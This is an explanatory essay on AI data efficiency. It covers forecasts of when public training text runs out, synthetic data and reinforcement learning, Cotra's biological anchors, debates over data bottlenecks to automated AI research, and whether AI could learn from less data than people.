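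At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would go from 10^27 operations in late 2026 to 5 × 10^28 in early 2029, close to Epoch's median date. Growth may be slower. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the largest training run grew only that fast, it would reach 5 × 10^28 operations in late 2030.

### How many years would better efficiency buy?

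Suppose demand for text grows 2.5-fold a year and a new training method needs only a tenth as much text for the same result. Demand is 2.5 times higher after one year, 6.25 times after two and 15.6 times after three, so growth cancels out the tenfold gain about halfway through the third year. In general, an F-fold gain postpones the shortage by log F ÷ log 2.5 years. Each factor of ten therefore adds about two and a half years, so a thousandfold gain gives a delay of about 7.5 years and a millionfold gain about 15.

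Finding more usable text delays a shortage just as needing less of it would. Between 2022 and 2024, Epoch raised its estimate of the stock from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a 30-fold increase in the stock should delay the shortage by 3.9 years, and Epoch's median date did move by about four years, from 2024 to 2028.

The calculation is sensitive to how fast demand grows:

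| Growth in demand | Source of the growth rate | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year | Training runs grow 2.6-fold, split evenly between parameters and text | 4.8 years | 14 years | 29 years |
| 2.4-fold a year | Epoch's 2024 forecast | 2.6 years | 7.9 years | 16 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | The example above | 2.5 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
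| 3.7-fold a year | Epoch's list of datasets | 1.8 years | 5.3 years | 11 years |

If the amount of data used to train AI grows 2.5-fold a year, closing the 165,000-fold gap in data efficiency between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Patel's estimate for a person would delay a shortage by 13 years, from 2028 to 2041. The 12.9-fold gain that Q Labs measured in a small experiment would delay it by less than three years, even if the gain held at full scale.

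All of these figures assume that growth continues unchanged, which is unlikely over long periods. Fifteen years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply the demand for text by about a million. If parameters grew equally fast, the largest training run would need about a trillion times as much computing power as it does today. Developers would almost certainly run short of chips, electricity or money first. A thousandfold gain in data efficiency might therefore prevent a text shortage for as long as forecasters can usefully look ahead, while a tenfold gain would not.

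The calculation also treats the gain in data efficiency as a single event. If methods improve steadily, the effect is larger. Demand for text that starts at 33 trillion tokens and grows 2.5-fold a year would reach 300 trillion in 2.4 years. If data efficiency also doubled every year, demand would grow only 1.25-fold a year and take almost ten years to reach 300 trillion. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, demand would not grow at all.

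Efficiency may not change how much text developers use, though. A company with a better method would probably still train on all the good text it could get, because more text would improve the model further. Developers might therefore still run out of new text on the original date, but progress could continue without it for the years gained. The most data-efficient methods also need much more computing power per token, which could slow progress.

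Even without a better method, progress would not stop in the year the text ran out, because developers could keep enlarging their models while training on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve models as much as another 100-fold increase in computing power used in the usual way, after which the gains level off. At fivefold growth a year, a 100-fold increase takes just under three years. A tenfold gain in data efficiency would add about the same amount of time, which is consistent with the Chinchilla law, under which larger models can reduce the data needed by at most about tenfold.

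### Quantity, quality and coverage

Running out of public text is only one way for data to limit AI. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- **Quantity.** Developers need more of a kind of data they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming exercises of the same difficulty.
- **Quality.** They have examples of a skill, but need better ones, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem. Filtering out bad text also raises quality.
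- **Coverage.** They lack data about some knowledge or skill altogether. They may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel, for example, but no record of how anyone built one.

Epoch's forecast is mainly about the quantity of data, with an adjustment for quality, and children's word counts are also evidence about quantity. A five-year-old who has heard 34 million words can talk, so a sufficiently good learner doesn't need trillions of words to acquire a language. If developers could match this efficiency, they could train a model to write grammatical English without using most of the web.

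The same child knows nothing about closing a company's accounts, and hearing another 34 million words at home would not help much. An accountant learns from colleagues, company files and corrected mistakes, and little of that material is on the public web. A model as data-efficient as a person would still need similar sources. The LittleLearner models had a mild version of this problem, since more training on filtered text did little to teach them what the filter had removed.

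willdepue argues that coverage is the main constraint on automating the economy, because so much working knowledge exists only inside organisations or in people's heads. On this view, models would already be as good at accounting and legal advice as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them. This is plausible, but programming also has an advantage that more data wouldn't give to law: a computer can test whether a program works, while nobody can run a contract to see whether it would survive a dispute.

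Data efficiency still matters for coverage, because it determines how much a company has to record. Forethought suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, producing about 300 years of experience. That is more than seven 40-year careers, which should be plenty for a learner as efficient as a person but might be far too little for today's methods. At 2,000 working hours a year, 1,000 people would record about 670,000 hours in four months, and according to Patel, even millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for robots.

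The relevant human figure is how long an adult takes to learn a job, which may be a few days for a warehouse worker but is more than a decade for a surgeon. A child's vocabulary doesn't help estimate either time. Even the adult figure is hard to use for robots, because a human trainee arrives with years of practice at handling objects.

Permission to train on recordings may be harder to get than the recordings themselves. Many companies regard their internal data as an advantage over competitors, and Forethought notes that AI developers currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests exclusive deals, in which a model trained on one company's data works only for that company. Such deals would protect the company's advantage, but the developer would have to train models to do the same job separately for each customer, which would be much more expensive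 if data efficiency is poor.

Forethought expects automated AI research to produce methods as data-efficient as people before most of this workplace data is needed. If it doesn't, Forethought thinks all three kinds of shortage could be obstacles. It thinks limited data quantity and quality are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs.

### Can models make their own data?

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that it had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and programming. Models trained on other models' writing also risk gradually losing the variety of human text.

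More recent methods reduce this danger by starting from human text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) presents SynPro, which uses a limited collection of human text to generate training text that stays faithful to the original. The researchers trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the text recommended under the Chinchilla law. They conclude that human text is underused rather than exhausted, and that synthetic versions can help a model learn more from it without a loss of variety.

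The largest of these models had only about 4 billion tokens of human text, roughly 1/8,000 of DeepSeek's total, so the method may help less at full scale. Forethought reports that purely synthetic text often works less well than a mix of synthetic and human text. A reworded passage contains only facts that were in the original or in the model that reworded it. Rewording can therefore ease a shortage of quantity, and perhaps of quality if the new version is clearer, but it does little for coverage.

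Reinforcement learning can add information that no human text contained, because a test shows which of a model's attempts succeeded. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 suggests that reinforcement learning can make up for a lack of text, and other models show the same pattern. Radar Digital reports from Kaplan's data that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. Test settings differed somewhat between models, so small differences may not mean much, but the settings can't easily explain o3's 12-point lead.

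Forethought thinks the same thing happened across the industry in 2025. A shortage of high-quality web text held progress back, but reinforcement learning and other new techniques made up for it. If so, a mild data bottleneck has already arrived, and most users would not have noticed it.

But reinforcement learning also needs data, namely tasks that are hard enough to teach a model something and whose answers can be scored. willdepue says developers are quickly running out of hard tasks too, and that human experts now write a large share of new ones. Forethought says skills learned this way still transfer only weakly to other work, so a developer may need separate tasks for each part of a job.

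willdepue estimates that AI developers already spend about $7 billion a year on data from outside suppliers, and expects the total to pass $100 billion by 2030. Spending would have to almost double every year to get there. The forecast assumes that current methods will stay about as hungry for data as they are now. A large gain in data efficiency could make much of that spending unnecessary, or it could make each expert's examples more valuable and lead companies to buy data for jobs that are too specialised to be worth covering today.

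## How have forecasters used the human learner, and which uses hold up?

Some forecasters have used the human learner to predict how much computing power very capable AI will need, and when developers will be able to afford it. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Holden Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting transformative AI* as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future".

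### Cotra's biological anchors

Each anchor is a quantity from biology that might be close to the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train such a system:

- **Lifetime:** the operations one human brain performs while growing up.
- **Neural network:** the operations it would take to train a model about as powerful as the brain, if it learned the way current models do.
- **Genome:** the same, but for a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, in a training process that resembles natural selection.
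- **Evolution:** the operations that all nervous systems have performed since the first animals with neurons.

Epoch AI explains that the lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32, which is about a billion seconds. Multiplying that by Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 operations a second gives 10^24 operations. Data enters the calculation only through the number of seconds, because the model would have one lifetime of experience to learn from.

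Data has a much larger role in the neural-network anchors, which use this formula:

Training operations = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether the model is doing well. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that runs a company. K × P^α is the number of stretches of experience, each H seconds long, that the model needs. It grows with the model's number of parameters, P.

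Cotra set F at around 10^16, ten times the brain's rate, because AI designs in 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. P was about 300 trillion, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses. The median result ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations depending on the horizon, and Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

Dividing each anchor's operations by F gives the seconds of experience it implies. For the shortest horizon, 10^31 divided by 10^16 is 10^15 seconds, or a million 32-year lives. So even the neural-network anchor that needs the least compute implies about a million times as much data as a person takes in over 32 years.

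| Anchor | Operations | Experience implied, in 32-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before adjustments | 10^24 | 1 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 1 million |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 300 million |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10 trillion |
| Evolution | 10^41 | Every animal that ever had neurons |

Cotra gave the neural-network anchors 65% of the weight and the lifetime anchor only 5%, partly because many models already needed far more data than a person. She also expected human designs to be less efficient than evolved ones, and her adjusted median for the lifetime anchor was about 10^28, or 10,000 times the brain's total. She gave all the anchors together 90% and reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

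Cotra then projected when somebody could afford that much computing. She estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050, figures she restates in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*.

### Does biology constrain engineers?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and chips work too differently for the number of operations one performs to be a good guide to how many the other needs. He argued that the number a machine needs depends on how much its designers know, and that a single good idea can change it.

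In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain's speed to predict human-level AI by about 2010. According to *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page based on the blogger Scott Alexander's account, Yudkowsky thought Moravec's mistake was to ignore training. If there is a right anchor for training, Yudkowsky places it somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, which gets as much as possible out of each experience. He expected new methods to move AI from evolution's end of the range towards childhood's. In Cotra's numbers, the range runs from 10^24 to 10^41, which is far too wide to give a date.

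Steven Byrnes, who thinks most of the brain learns from scratch, defends the lifetime anchor. He argues that current models' data needs are irrelevant because those models learn very differently from brains, and that a machine using the brain's learning method should need about as much data as a brain does.

Nobody has built such a machine, so later progress doesn't refute Byrnes, but it does show that a lifetime's worth of computing isn't enough by itself. Training Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, took more than 10^24 operations in 2022. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about ten times the brain's lifetime total, and GPT-6 Astra's training used nearly a thousand times. If Byrnes is right, developers have had enough computing power for years and lack only the method, and forecasters can't use the lifetime anchor to predict when they will find it.

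Cotra's report has held up better in explaining why AI would improve than in predicting when. In his February 2026 reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits the report with predicting the current boom and recognising how much progress would come from larger models. But he no longer considers a date in the 2050s plausible, and says most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

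Part of the error was probably in how fast training would become more efficient. Cotra assumed that the computing needed under the short-horizon and genome anchors would halve every three years, a fourfold saving between 2020 and 2026. Even the lower of Anson Ho's two estimates, threefold a year, gives a saving of more than 700-fold over those six years. Patel and Han's small experiments found a much smaller saving, though better text alone still gave 12-fold. Cotra therefore underestimated the saving, but it is uncertain by how much. This fits Yudkowsky's point that engineers' knowledge matters more than what brains do.

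Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms but still finds the method useful for setting limits on when human-level AI will arrive. The evolution anchor can serve as a rough upper limit, since anyone who could rerun evolution should eventually get something as capable as a person. But the anchor's estimate of 10^41 operations is about 10^14 times what Astra used, and reaching it would take 20 more years of fivefold annual growth. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. The limit is therefore more useful for answering the claim that human-level AI is impossible than for choosing between 2030 and 2045.

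### People as proof that efficient learning is possible

Forethought uses people in a different way, as evidence that a data-efficient learning method exists. Its argument has four steps:

1. People learn jobs from little data, so some method of doing this is possible.
2. Once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers can look for such a method inside a data centre.
3. A method that they develop on digital tasks will also work on other tasks.
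4. AI will then need no more examples of a job than a person does, and companies could record that many within months.

The first step is sound, although evolution's contribution means that the method may have been very hard to find. Forethought describes four routes for AI and doesn't assume that it must learn exactly as people do. The routes are better training from scratch, better in-context learning, synthetic data, and an entirely new approach. Forethought is unsure whether better training from scratch will match people. It expects that better in-context learning will require a model to keep a record of its internal states, not just words, so that it can build up new concepts while doing a job.

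The second step might be circular. AI would have to develop a new learning method before it could learn efficiently, and developing one is itself a task with few examples to learn from. Forethought accepts that this is a real problem. A current model understands the transformer because it has read millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that involve it, but no such material would exist for a method that AI invented last week. Automated researchers could write the missing material themselves, but that takes computing power, and models may learn less from it than from human writing. Forethought would be surprised if such problems made the whole process take more than twice as long, though this estimate is a judgement.

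A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a stronger version of the objection. Good researchers learn to tell which experiments are promising, and at the edge of a field they have to learn this from a handful of results. Rapid self-improvement might therefore be impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people. The TasteVal results are some evidence against this, because Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts, even though it learns from data far less efficiently than people do. But those tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and none required inventing a new way to learn.

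### Would the method transfer?

For the third step, Forethought distinguishes a trained network from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to train networks for both games. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to study string theory.

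In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) adds that developers first worked out how to train reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and such models are now useful in many other areas. Satheesh and colleagues provide further evidence, since they applied data-efficient training methods to molecules, DNA and crystals after similar methods had worked on text.

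These are famous successes, however, and methods that failed to transfer attract less attention. A method can also transfer without being efficient in its new setting. Transformers can control robots, but millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to make robots good at open-ended work. Forethought's argument depends on the efficiency transferring too. Forethought suggests developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or accounting software, and repeating this until the method works on all of them. Success across such varied tasks would be good evidence of transfer, though none of them involves handling physical objects.

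Researchers could also choose the wrong method because their experiments are too small. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses how breakthroughs such as the transformer show their benefits only at large scale. Automated researchers sharing a fixed supply of chips might test thousands of ideas at small scale and reject the best one.

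### No data to be efficient with

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks a better learning method would be of limited use because records of most skills don't exist, and without records of a task, even making a learner a thousand times more efficient doesn't help. Models are good at programming partly because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, it contains descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

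One problem with simulated practice is that a company needs to know whether the simulation rewards the right things. Reed mentions SWE-bench, a programming test on which human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. He also argues that some information can't be simulated. For example, nobody knows which of several new products customers will prefer until they go on sale.

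This is a good argument against expecting a model to be an expert in everything before it is deployed. It's a weaker argument against efficient learning, because a new employee also starts with no practice at the job. An AI model that learned as quickly as a good trainee would still need practice, but much less of it. It could pick up most jobs by doing them, and would need far fewer customers willing to put up with its mistakes.

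Reed answers that researchers can't perfect such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on, which evolution had. Forethought draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history, because evolution never tested people on algebra or accounting, yet they can learn both. We have only one example of evolution producing such a learner, and one example can't settle how varied the problems need to be.

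Forethought and Reed disagree more about how long it will take to get real-world data than about whether it is necessary. Forethought guesses that, in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a period of rapid self-improvement. Reed expects that AI companies will have to work through the economy industry by industry. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he adds that a lack of data would also slow the self-improvement. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies there that "the market economy will find a way." Permission to use companies' records may matter more than either side's view of learning.

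### Spreading the cost over billions of uses

*The data black hole at the center of AI* argues that AI can be very profitable even if the data gap never closes, because a company trains a model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

The cost of expert data per use depends on how often the skill is needed. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. If 100 bankers worked 1,000 hours each, the bill would be $15 million. Spread over 10 million uses, that is $1.50 each, far less than the cost of an hour of a banker's time. But if the skill were needed only 1,000 times, the cost would be $15,000 a use, and hiring a banker would probably be cheaper.

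The argument is convincing for common tasks, and Patel cites the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue as evidence that such tasks are worth a lot. It is weak for rare tasks and for jobs that change faster than a company can collect examples. It also fails where nobody has recorded the work, because spreading the cost of expensive data only helps if the data can be bought.

In June, Patel offered to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI would complement their work. For forecasting, the most important point is that the amount of data a person takes in over a lifetime isn't a limit on how much AI can use. People learn from 200 million tokens partly because they don't live long enough to read 33 trillion, and a company isn't limited by a human lifespan.

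### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel used to think that poor data efficiency would also stop AI from automating AI research. He found it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a machine that had it. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes his view that robotics is mainly a problem of algorithms, because a learner like a person could already do useful work with existing robots. Without such a learner, developers have to send people into a thousand homes to record how to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

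By November 2026, Patel thought AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected automated research to then make so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade Patel. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Critics such as the philosopher Toby Ord reply that AI still shows little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that AI solved the problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less than mathematics does, because a developer mainly wants to know whether a change improves training, and can find out by trying it.

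He also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research:

- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its own use of AI probably explained most of the increase.
- The heaviest-using tenth of OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.
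- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

The first is the most informative, because the other two measure how much the companies use AI rather than what they get from it. Cotra and Denain also describe a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which fits an acceleration too but has other possible explanations.

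Patel still holds his view of the gap. In his later reply to critics, he says that weak learning makes models less productive, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he now thinks a model with this weakness can do the research needed to fix it. The results in mathematics are good evidence for that, since they show that a model trained on vast amounts of text can discover things no person has. They are weaker evidence about how long the fix will take, because a proof is either right or wrong, while a learning method that looks good in a small experiment may not work as well in a large one.

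Other forecasters still expect advanced AI to take longer. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of that explosion above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. None of these forecasts depends on the number of words a child hears.

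### Could AI need less data than a person?

The floor is the claim that no learner can match people with less data than people receive. One argument for it is that evolution had strong reasons to make people data-efficient, since an animal that learns slowly may die before it learns enough. Forethought's podcast discusses an estimate, based on the Chinchilla law, that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. James Tillman, a researcher at Forethought, doubts the estimate, but it illustrates how much a short life might favour a large brain that learns from little data.

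This makes human data efficiency hard to beat, but not impossible. Evolution had to work with slow neurons, a skull that fits through the birth canal and a brain that runs on about 20 watts. It also couldn't copy one animal's memories into another. AI developers don't face these constraints.

Developers can already train a model on the same data hundreds of times, as they did with ELC-BERT and q0. People can reread a book, but they can't repeat all the experiences of their childhood. The evidence that repetition reduces the need for new text is therefore strong, although repetition has mostly helped models catch up with people rather than overtake them.

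Video games provide clearer evidence against the floor. Forethought mentions EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced in 2021. It learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play, roughly as much practice as the human testers had, and its median score was higher than theirs. Between moves, it learned from play simulated with its own predictions of what would happen next, and it reused old experience. It also started from random parameters, while the testers had spent decades seeing and moving. So the floor doesn't hold for at least some narrow skills. However, Atari games are simple and give constant feedback, and no machine has matched a person's full range of abilities from a lifetime's data.

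Developers can also use more computing on each example. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations by age 18, which works out to 3 × 10^15 for each of the 200 million tokens Patel assumes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used about 3 × 10^11 operations per token, which is 10,000 times fewer. Even q0's longest run used only about 10^13 for each distinct token. Much of the brain's work has nothing to do with language, so a fair comparison would show a smaller gap. Still, people may look efficient partly because they think so much about each thing they hear. The small gain from q0's last 700 passes suggests that extra computing helps only if the method uses it well.

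There is less evidence about perfect recall. A computer can store every word it receives, but a model's parameters lose or blur much of the text the model has read. Memory does seem to reduce the experience a model needs within a task, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its hidden reasoning between moves. But that result compares Astra with a version of itself that remembered less, so it doesn't show how much Astra gained from remembering more than a person would.

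The last advantage is that copies of a model can share what they learn. Forethought points out that no person can have ten years' experience with a brand-new technique, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once. If 1,000 copies practise for ten hours each and the company trains the next version on all their attempts, that version starts with 10,000 hours of experience. Developers already combine experience this way in reinforcement learning. A skill then has to be learned only once, whereas every new surgeon needs another decade of training. Sharing greatly shortens the time that practice takes, but it doesn't reduce the total amount of practice, so it can't disprove the floor.
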